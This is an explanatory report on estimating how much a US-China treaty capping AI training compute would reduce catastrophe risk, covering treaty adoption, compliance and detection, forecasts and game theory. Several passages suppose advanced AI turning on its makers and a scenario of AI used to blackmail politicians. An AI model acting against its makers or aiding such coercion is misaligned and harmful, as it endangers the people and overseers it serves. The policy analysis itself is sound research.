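# Estimating how much an AI treaty would reduce risk: adoption, compliance and effectiveness

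## What an AI treaty would have to achieve

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies inside their borders, develop or use artificial intelligence. The most ambitious proposals aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their proponents think developers are on course to build it before anyone knows how to control it. No such treaty is in force. Anyone deciding whether to support a treaty, or which version to support, needs an estimate of how much it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A treaty can fail to reduce that chance in several separate ways.

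Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The cap does nothing if one of them signs but never ratifies. It does little if either secretly trains a larger model and nobody notices in time. Even if everyone complies, the cap reduces risk only to the extent that the danger comes from large training runs. An estimate has to put a number on each of these factors, which requires some knowledge of treaty law, computing hardware and probability.

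### From negotiation to withdrawal

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement, whatever its title, by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* counts conventions, protocols and some declarations as treaties if the parties meant to bind themselves.

Negotiators first agree on a text, a step lawyers call "adoption". Estimates of a treaty's prospects use the word more broadly, to also include signature by the states the treaty cannot do without, ratification, and entry into force. The rest of this report uses the broader sense.

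Signing an important treaty usually does not bind a state to it. A signature signals willingness to proceed and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate before the president can ratify it. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), such treaties make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era. Most of the others are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without a two-thirds Senate vote and rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers.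 A US-China training cap could therefore take more than one domestic route, and some routes are considerably harder than others.

A state that ratifies a treaty may not be bound by it yet, because a treaty becomes legally binding only when it meets its own conditions for entry into force. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* shows how much these conditions vary. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs every state named in one of its annexes, so any one that stays out can delay it indefinitely. A treaty between two states can enter into force as soon as they exchange ratifications. The wait can be long even when things go well. States adopted the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas on 19 June 2023, and a United Nations notice gives 17 January 2026 as the date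 of its entry into force, almost thirty-one months later. Some treaties let willing states apply the rules provisionally in the meantime.

Once the treaty is in force, the parties have to implement it by changing domestic law, reporting on their own conduct, admitting inspectors and settling disputes. Not all of the procedures for this have to exist at the start. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, left its procedure for dealing with violators for later, and the parties adopted a detailed one in 1992.

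States can also leave a treaty. Many treaties set a notice period, which is as short as three months for one human rights protocol. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state must give at least twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Withdrawals do not normally end a treaty, even when membership falls below the number originally required for it to take effect, so a treaty can remain in force after the most important states have left.

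Governments can skip most of this by making a political commitment instead, a joint statement or memorandum that creates no obligation under international law. For example, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI and autonomy among the United States' recent non-binding instruments. Breaking a political commitment can damage a government's reputation but has no legal consequences.

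A legally binding agreement is not always better than a non-binding one. In the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argues that binding form probably improves compliance, since ratification signals commitment at home and other states judge a broken treaty more harshly. But it may also keep states out or lead them to promise less. His example of a non-binding text that worked is the Helsinki declaration of 1975, whose regular review conferences kept attention on human rights in the Soviet bloc. Bodansky says nobody knows the net effect, because a test would have to vary legal form and hold everything else constant. An estimate for the training cap therefore has to specify the legal form before assigning any numbers. The president would not need a Senate vote for a political version, so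 it has a better chance of adoption, but states might comply with it less.

### Compute and chips

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a training process adjusts repeatedly using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. Developers train large models on thousands of specialised AI chips working together. One widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, performs up to about 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format, and people express the capacity of other hardware in H100-equivalents.

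In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most regulate models above some level of training compute. Compute is a practical target. More of it tends to produce a more capable model, which can be more dangerous, so a threshold works as a first filter. Chips are also physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so they can be found, withheld and counted. How well compute tracks danger is contested, and the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, although some trigger oversight and others a ban.

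### Two proposals in outline

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed draft and includes commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join. They make up its first Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

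The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. The ceiling is lower than current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the authors' figures. They would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

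To make the limits enforceable, the coalition locates existing chips, tracks new ones, and forbids clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At full theoretical speed, sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whereas ten thousand would need a little over a day. Sixteen could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week, so the cluster limit is much better at enforcing the ban above 10²⁴ than the monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

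The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable systems. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against states that stay outside, and could go as far as disrupting their projects. The restrictions would last until experts can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. The authors concede that the political will for all this does not exist yet, and propose to build up to it in stages.

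The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario by a group of forecasters in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and companies in several countries advance together under shared limits. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (the forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of them) and move them into data centres that each side can audit. A ceiling on AI capability then rises at the same pace in both countries. It pauses in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human minds, while researchers use AI systems at that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

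The group recommends the deal and predicts only its consequences. American leaders in the scenario make good choices because the group decided they would, so the scenario is no evidence about whether a real American government would sign. It is more useful for judging what might happen afterwards.

The two plans also need a deal to last for very different lengths of time. Alexander names collapse of the deal as the main risk of going too slowly, citing the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in 2026, and the short-lived Iran nuclear deal. If the chance of collapse were 3% each year, a figure invented for illustration, a deal would have a 72% chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 40% chance of surviving thirty.

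In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a milder design, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

### Participation, compliance and stringency

The practice of breaking a treaty's effect into factors comes from the study of environmental agreements. In *The Durban Platform*, Bodansky (2012) treats effectiveness as a function of how stringent the commitments are, how many states take part, and how far they comply. Weakness in any one factor undermines the whole, however strong the other two are. His later essay on the Paris agreement credits this view to the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), a study of why some environmental treaties change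 what states do and most do not.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, applied the test to the climate agreements of the time. The UN climate convention of 1992 had nearly every state as a member and perfect compliance, but it required nobody to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require cuts from industrial countries. The United States stayed out. Canada ratified, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target, and it later withdrew. Barrett also argued that Kyoto's cuts were so modest that global emissions would have kept rising even with full membership and perfect compliance.

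Strengthening one factor can also weaken another. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan would ratify only with generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, so negotiators made the treaty less stringent to get them to join. In a made-up example, members account for 80% of world emissions, promise to halve their emissions and deliver 90% of the promised cut, so world emissions fall by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. If the promised cut rises to 70%, but participation falls to 60% and delivery to 70% in response, world emissions fall by only 29%. Multiplying the factors is a simplification. Bodansky wrote of an "immensely complex equation", and added that a weak treaty can be more useful than it looks if it leads to a stronger one.

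AI fits this scheme imperfectly. Emissions add up, so a climate treaty covering half the world can still do roughly half the good, minus the effect of industry moving to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, the share of states that have joined matters less than whether every state able to build one has either joined or been held back, which is closer to a yes-or-no event with a probability than to a percentage. Stringency also works differently, because a FLOP is only a proxy for danger, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm directly. An AI estimate therefore has to include the share of the risk that would disappear if the restricted activity were held down, which a climate estimate can nearly take for granted.

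### Conditional probability

Once some of the factors are probabilities, each has to assume that the earlier steps have already succeeded. A dinner invitation shows why. A host invites ten neighbours. Five accept, four of those five turn up, and nobody who declined does. The chance that a neighbour picked at random turns up is 4 in 10. The chance that a neighbour turns up *given* that he or she accepted is 4 in 5. The second figure is a conditional probability, and mathematicians write it with a vertical bar that stands for "given":

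P(accepts and turns up) = P(accepts) × P(turns up | accepts) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

A host who multiplied 0.5 by the overall figure of 0.4 would count the same refusals twice, expect only two guests and run short of food.

An estimate of compliance with a training cap should likewise be the chance that Washington and Beijing comply given that both have ratified. It would be a mistake to judge this by today's governments, which have shown no will to accept such a cap. Governments that had ratified would probably be more worried about AI, and readier both to keep the rules and to punish violations. But a government may also ratify because it expects to cheat without being caught, which would lower the chance of compliance.

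## Setting out the calculation

Every quantity in the calculation needs a precise definition before anyone can estimate it. For example, to estimate the chance that Beijing complies with a treaty it has ratified, we need to know which treaty it is, how long Beijing has to comply and which lapses count as violations.

### Wording the question

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) sets a good standard for defining forecasts precisely. It proposes that regulators run forecasting models with access to AI companies' code and research notes, and intervene when the forecast chance of a disaster gets too high. Vague questions would make this trigger useless, so Abaluck wants every forecast to be as exact as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, prediction markets that pay traders according to whether a stated event happens. Each forecast must specify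 a condition, an outcome with a severity threshold, a deadline, a geographical scope and AI's role in causing the outcome.

In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The task is to estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by 1 June 2029. For an incident to count, access to the model must be either a "but-for" cause, meaning that the deaths would not have happened without it, or a substantial contributing factor.

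A treaty estimate also has to describe the world without the treaty. Abaluck says that forecasts of how a policy would change the risk matter more for decisions than forecasts of the risk alone, but depend heavily on the details of the policy. The question therefore has to specify those details.

A fair estimate of a treaty's effect compares the futures in which states would sign with those same futures if the treaty fell through at the last moment. Comparing futures in which states sign with futures in which they do not could make a useful treaty look harmful. Governments may be more likely to sign after a frightening accident, so the futures with a treaty could be more dangerous than those without one.

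Countries can cooperate on AI without a treaty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries had agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House said would begin by November. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Any risk these arrangements remove would also be gone without a training cap, so the cap should get no credit for it.

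Published estimates of AI risk need adjusting before anyone uses them as the risk without a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing agreements through the chips themselves, points out that a surveyed 10% chance of catastrophe already allows for the possibility that states coordinate. The chance without coordination should be higher. How much higher depends on how likely and how effective the respondents thought coordination would be. To use invented figures, suppose they gave coordination a 20% chance and thought it would halve the risk. If B is the risk without coordination, then 0.2 × 0.5B + 0.8B = 10%, so B is about 11%. If they gave coordination a 50% chance and thought it would remove four fifths of the risk, B would be about 17%.

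The choice of period can matter even more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines asking a council of experts how likely human extinction is over, say, the next 25 years if an agreement is in place and if it has ended. A shorter period might give a very different answer, because a treaty that postpones a catastrophe until just after the period ends looks as good as one that prevents it.

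*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an extreme example. In its economic model, a leading country and a follower six months behind develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the second point, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in an unrestrained race and 7% with a two-year joint pause. If each country's development stays dangerous until that country reaches it, the chance with the same pause is 79%. The inputs are illustrative, but the two pause estimates differ only in when the model stops counting risk.

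### The training cap in exact terms

We can now fully define the US-China training cap. The limits come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The dates and the death toll are arbitrary values chosen for this example.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agreement | A legally binding treaty between the United States and China, in force by 31 December 2029. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Both countries register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to inspection. |
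| Alternative | No binding limit on training. Existing talks, the incident channel and domestic laws continue. |
| Catastrophe | An event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population |
| Period | 1 January 2030 to 31 December 2039 |
| Role of AI | A but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor |

Under the draft, each country has 120 days from entry into force to register the location, type and number of the chips in its large clusters. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If the treaty took effect on the last permitted day, the register would not be complete until the end of April 2030.

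Under this wording, a permanent loss of human control that killed no one would not count as a catastrophe, and someone who worries mainly about that would have to add it. A catastrophe that the treaty delays from 2035 to 2045 counts as avoided, so anyone interested in the longer run would need to repeat the estimate with a later end date.

The example is also weaker than the draft because it leaves out the restrictions on research and the measures against states that stay outside the treaty. Without the research restrictions, better algorithms would keep making the cap less effective. Without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect that a US-China halt would last only until the next country caught up, probably a couple of years. Leaving out both makes it easier to see what a cap does by itself.

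### The formula

With the question fixed, the estimate is

expected risk reduction = B × A × K × E + N − H

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | Baseline risk: the chance of the catastrophe in the period if there is no treaty |
| A | Adoption: the chance that both states sign and ratify, and that the treaty enters into force by the deadline |
| K | The chance that neither country completes a forbidden training run during the period, given that the treaty is in force |
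| E | Effectiveness: the share of baseline risk that disappears if neither country does |
| N | Benefits that arise outside this chain, such as restraint by other states |
| H | Risk that the agreement adds |

The product comes from comparing two outcomes. With probability A × K the cap takes effect and holds, and the risk falls from B to B × (1 − E). Otherwise the risk stays at B. The expected risk is therefore

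A × K × B × (1 − E) + (1 − A × K) × B = B − B × A × K × E

and the last term is the reduction. N and H are in percentage points and already include the chance that each benefit or harm occurs. They stand outside the product because they can arise even when the chain breaks. A failed negotiation might still change other states' views of AI, for instance, or it might worsen relations between Washington and Beijing.

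The value to use for A depends on what the estimate is for. For a treaty already in force, A is 1. A campaigner deciding whether to support a treaty needs the change in A that the campaign would cause. If the campaign would raise the chance of adoption from 5% to 6% (invented figures), that change is 0.01.

K (compliance) and E (effectiveness) are easy to confuse, and an estimate can end up counting the same failure in both. If China trains a model above the cap in a hidden data centre, that is a breach of the treaty and lowers K. If a model that was legal under the cap causes the catastrophe, or a third country builds the dangerous system, both parties have kept the treaty, so the failure lowers E instead. The training cap could therefore have a K close to 1 and still do little to reduce risk.

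### Why detection belongs inside K

Detection looks like one more link to multiply in after compliance. But it matters only if somebody cheats, so it has to go inside K:

K = 1 − v(1 − d·r)

Here v is the chance that a party makes a serious attempt to cheat, d is the chance that the other side discovers the attempt in time, and r is the chance that the other side's response then stops it. The chance that an attempt is discovered and stopped is d·r, so the chance that a party makes a serious attempt and is not stopped is v(1 − d·r).

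With the invented values v = 0.3, d = 0.7 and r = 0.6, nobody makes a serious attempt to cheat in 70 out of a hundred such treaties. Inspectors discover 21 of the other 30 attempts in time, and the response stops 12.6 of those 21 on average. The cap therefore holds in 70 + 12.6 = 82.6 cases out of a hundred, so K is about 0.83.

Multiplying "compliance 0.7" by "detection 0.7" would give 0.49, which is too low. It counts 21 of the seventy honest treaties as failures because inspectors would have missed a violation had there been one. It also gives no credit for the attempts that inspectors help to stop. Because K multiplies the rest of the chain, this mistake lowers the whole product by about 41%.

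In the definition of v, a "serious" violation is what treaty law calls a material breach, one that affects the purpose of the treaty. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) distinguishes such breaches from technical violations, such as missed reporting deadlines and mistakes in declarations. An attempt to hide a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore counts toward v, but a chip register that arrives a week late does not.

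Likewise, a discovery counts towards d only if it comes early enough. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from almost forty years of arms control that the only workable standard is to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Gan's model suggests how long that time might be. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of a joint pause needs 12 months to overtake the leader. Because both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a follower that starts after one year of compliance needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Finding a secret project ten months after it began would therefore be early enough if the cheating started with the pause, but too late if it started a year in. A single value of d for a ten-year treaty is an average over years with different deadlines for detection.

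The response needs its own factor because detection often leads to nothing. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point a year later in an article that Roberts (2001) reexamines in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate, since punishing a violation that had already happened might endanger policies it cared about more, and he thought world opinion would fade too quickly to help. Half a century later, Ifft called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes", citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If r is zero, K equals 1 − v however good the inspectors are.

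A response can also protect the injured country without saving the treaty. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own AI development. That may restore its strategic position, but both countries are then racing and the cap has failed. So only responses that end the forbidden training should count towards r, such as sanctions that make the cheater stop or an operation that disables its data centre.

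The threat to restart can still help by lowering v. Iklé doubted that such threats would deter much, because a cheater that only loses the treaty may think it is no worse off than before. Gan's cheater does lose something, because it preferred the pause to the race. Whether the threat works therefore depends on whether the potential cheater values the treaty.

So v should fall as d and r rise. If better inspections raise d from 0.7 to 0.9 in the invented example and v stays at 0.3, K rises from 0.83 to 0.86. If the inspections also deter a third of the would-be cheaters, v falls to 0.2 and K reaches 0.91, with deterrence accounting for more than half of the total improvement.

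Deterring an attempt to cheat can require a much lower chance of detection than reliably stopping one. In Gan's worked example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make a government worse off, on average, if it cheats. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. These figures depend on values for survival and strategic control that Gan chose without evidence, and they assume that governments weigh expected gains against losses. Iklé thought sanctions would have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the 68% chance of success is more relevant for an adventurous government.

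### Partial success

The chain treats adoption and compliance as yes-or-no events, but a treaty can partly succeed. If the training cap held for seven years and then collapsed, that would count as a failure in K, even though the cap would have restrained training and given the world more time for safety research. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the cap just as a run of 10²⁶ does, but is probably much less dangerous.

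Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap has a 60% chance of lasting the decade and removing half of the baseline risk, a 25% chance of lapsing midway and removing a fifth, and a 15% chance of failing at once and removing nothing. The expected share removed is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35. In a yes-or-no chain, treating the midway lapse as a failure would give 0.30, and treating it as a success would give about 0.43.

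An event tree has a branch for each possible outcome, and each end point has its own probability and its own risk of catastrophe. The expected risk is the sum of probability times risk over all the end points. In Gan's game between the two governments, for example, the risk is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If we use invented probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for these outcomes under a treaty, the expected risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 15%, which is 25 percentage points below the risk of an open race. A chain that treated any breach as a return to the race would apply the 40% risk even when only one country advances, giving an expected risk of 19% and a reduction of 21 points.

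Branches are also useful when different kinds of cheating call for different evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They divide compliance into preventing states from acquiring uncontrolled resources, detecting all capacity outside the control regime, and preventing escape from it. For the training cap, this suggests separating runs on hidden chips from forbidden runs on registered ones. If a party tries at most one of these routes, K becomes

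K = 1 − v₁(1 − d₁·r₁) − v₂(1 − d₂·r₂)

With invented values of v₁ = 0.2 and d₁ = 0.6 for hidden chips, v₂ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.9 for registered ones, and r = 0.6 for both, K is again 0.83. Splitting the calculation by route lets the estimator judge d₁ from evidence about finding secret facilities and d₂ from evidence about inspecting declared ones. Open withdrawal can be a third route, with d equal to 1 because a state that leaves announces it.

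Falling compute needs would also let more actors break an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which a given policy stops working. If the training cap might reach that point before 2039, the tree should also separate early years from late ones.

Branching requires the estimator to put numbers on every end point. Six yes-or-no questions produce up to 64 end points, and most of those numbers would be guesses. A chain is good enough wherever every kind of failure leaves the risk roughly at its baseline. This is true of adopting the training cap, because a treaty between two states cannot enter into force if either fails to ratify it. Branches are worth adding after entry into force, when the possible failures differ much more in how dangerous they are.

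## Estimating whether the decisive states will sign

The adoption factor in the formula is A = s × e, where s is the chance that the necessary states sign and e is the chance that a signed treaty enters into force by the deadline. Past treaties provide plenty of evidence about e but less about s, because no government has ever signed a cap on AI training. An estimate of s has to rely on forecasts, what each government stands to gain or lose, and current diplomacy.

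### Which signatures count

A state's signature is decisive if the treaty would fail without it. The training cap is a simple case because it names only the United States and China. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI everywhere needs the signature of every state that could build it during the period, and probably of the states that could supply the builders. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control for AI policy, adds countries that host cloud services or could run part of a distributed training run.

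Each extra state whose signature is needed lowers s, but usually by less than it would if the states decided independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China each have a 20% chance of being willing to sign. If their decisions were independent, s would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But neither government would accept a cap that left the other free, and the same frightening event could persuade both. If China would sign in 60% of the cases where the United States would, s would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.

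Beijing and Washington have different reasons to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington may have to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Washington's reason to refuse is that it is ahead, by about six months in Kokotajlo's estimate on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026. Daley expects a leading state to refuse even monitoring if it thinks its lead could become decisive and lasting.

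### Forecasts of an agreement

The longest-running forecast is *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) on Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users submit. The question covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The forecast for 2030 was 20% in October 2024 and 19% in July 2025. By October 2025 it was 16%, from 22 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page. Metaculus settled the 2025 part of the question on 1 January 2025, so "2030" presumably means the start of that year, which is also the deadline for the training cap.

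A related Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers only whether the two countries will sign such a treaty, which they could do without becoming parties. In January 2025 its 19 forecasters gave 35% before 2030 and 71% before 2040. By October there were 26 forecasters, and the figures had fallen to 26% and 50%. These figures are higher than those for becoming a party, as expected, because signing is easier. The forecasts are too unstable to use for estimating e, which would be roughly 62% if we divided 16% by 26%. The 2040 forecast fell by 21 percentage points in nine months, with only seven more forecasters.

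A newer question more closely matches the training cap because it excludes treaties that only require monitoring. In June 2026, Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That estimate drew on 144 forecasters, several times as many as the earlier question had.

Prediction markets offer a second kind of evidence. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a play-money market on whether governments will adopt an enforced halt by the end of 2033. In March 2026 it stood at 23% and apparently had nine traders. That is higher than the Metaculus figure, but the deadline is five years later and the conditions do not require China to take part. They would be met if the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all adopted the halt, or if an American-led coalition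 adopted it and committed itself to coercing everyone else. Coordinated national policies count as well as treaties.

Plan A puts the chance of its plan "or something like it" at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, which recorded its interview with Kokotajlo in late July 2026. That range overlaps with everyone else's, even though one might expect a paper to be optimistic about the plan it recommends.

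| Event | Source and date | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2030 | 16% | 22 |
| The same | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2035 | 25% | 22 |
| Both countries sign such a treaty | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2030 | 26% | 26 |
| The same | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2035 | 40% | 26 |
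| The two countries agree to limit frontier AI development | Metaculus, June 2026 | 2029 | 9% | 144 |
| Enforced moratorium, with or without China | Manifold, March 2026 | End of 2033 | 23% | About 9 |
| Plan A or something like it | 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | None given | 5–20% | The plan's authors |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from how the question is worded. Under the loosest wording, the event has already happened. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says this followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. It did not require inspections or make either country give up any models or chips. A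 forecast that counts such a declaration as success does not help estimate whether the same governments would sign an enforced cap.

An estimator can now get a new AI forecast for a question worded exactly as needed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions about whether something will happen. Conditional questions, such as how a treaty would change the chance of a later event, remain difficult for them. Whether Washington and Beijing will sign by a given date is a traditional question, so it suits these systems better than most of the later factors do. However, nobody can check a forecast about 2029 until 2029.

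### Why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons

The low forecasts fit a general theory of why arms control is so rare even though rivals could often gain from it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), whose work Daley summarises, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. A government accepts a limit only if it can see enough of its rival's activity to catch cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the other side could exploit in a later crisis or war. If catching cheating requires more access than either side can safely give, they will not sign, even if both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

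Daley uses the nuclear test ban as a historical case. In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on underground tests required inspections, which also gave each side a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

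The trade-off between verification and secrecy is more severe for some technologies than others. Missile silos are large and fixed, and satellites can count them from outside. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to go inside and may see trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two. A large training cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Someone checking whether a training run stayed under a threshold could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings do secret work.

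Daley thinks fear of spying and demands for access reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. The remaining uncertainty helps domestic opponents argue that the treaty is unverifiable, and they demand more access, which increases the fear. Better analysis software does not necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same data. Daley proposes technology that would confirm compliance and disclose almost nothing else, but calls its success against a hostile state "conjecture".

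His test case is a bargain in which both countries keep developing AI and need only declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them. The training cap requires more because it would stop both countries from training models as large as some that already exist, and it would open every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to inspection, including many at military and intelligence facilities. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore implies a lower s for the cap than for a treaty that "controls or monitors".

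### When restraint is rational

Some scholars are more hopeful. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. In Wagman's view, enforceable rules can provide that confidence without trust.

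A small game shows how much confidence that takes. Give each country a score for each outcome, with all numbers invented: 10 if both hold back, 4 if both race, 8 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then

- holding back is worth 10p
- racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4p + 4

Holding back is better when p is above two thirds. Below that, both countries race, although both would prefer that neither did. If racing alone is worth 12, because the winner would gain a lasting advantage, then racing is worth 8p + 4. That is more than 10p for every possible p, so no amount of inspection would persuade a government to hold back.

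Hopeful and pessimistic scholars therefore disagree largely about what leaders think winning would be worth. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which rarely endanger the country that owns them. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions, so a country that won the race could lose everything. If leaders in Washington and Beijing agreed with him, the score for racing alone would fall well below 8 and the cap would be much easier to sign. If they think they can control the technology, the score may be closer to 12. Even in the favourable version of the game, two governments that distrust each other can go on racing, so rationality makes an agreement possible but not necessarily likely.

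### Warning events

Leaders' beliefs can change quickly after an accident or a serious misuse of AI. At a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development, one group imagined terrorists using an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries in 2026. In their scenario, the scandal leads to an American-led treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first, then complies to keep its access to AI computing power.

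The workshop is now mostly of historical interest. About twenty people took part, only five or six of them answered a typical question, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. The story also depends on China being at least five years behind. If the gap were about six months, the same threat would be weaker.

Warning events should still shape the estimate. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a severe one before the deadline, a 20% chance of signature if it happens and a 2% chance if it does not (all invented). Then

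s = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 9.2%

Nearly nine tenths of that probability depends on the warning occurring. The estimate should therefore roughly double as soon as it occurs, and fall gradually towards 2% if years pass without it.

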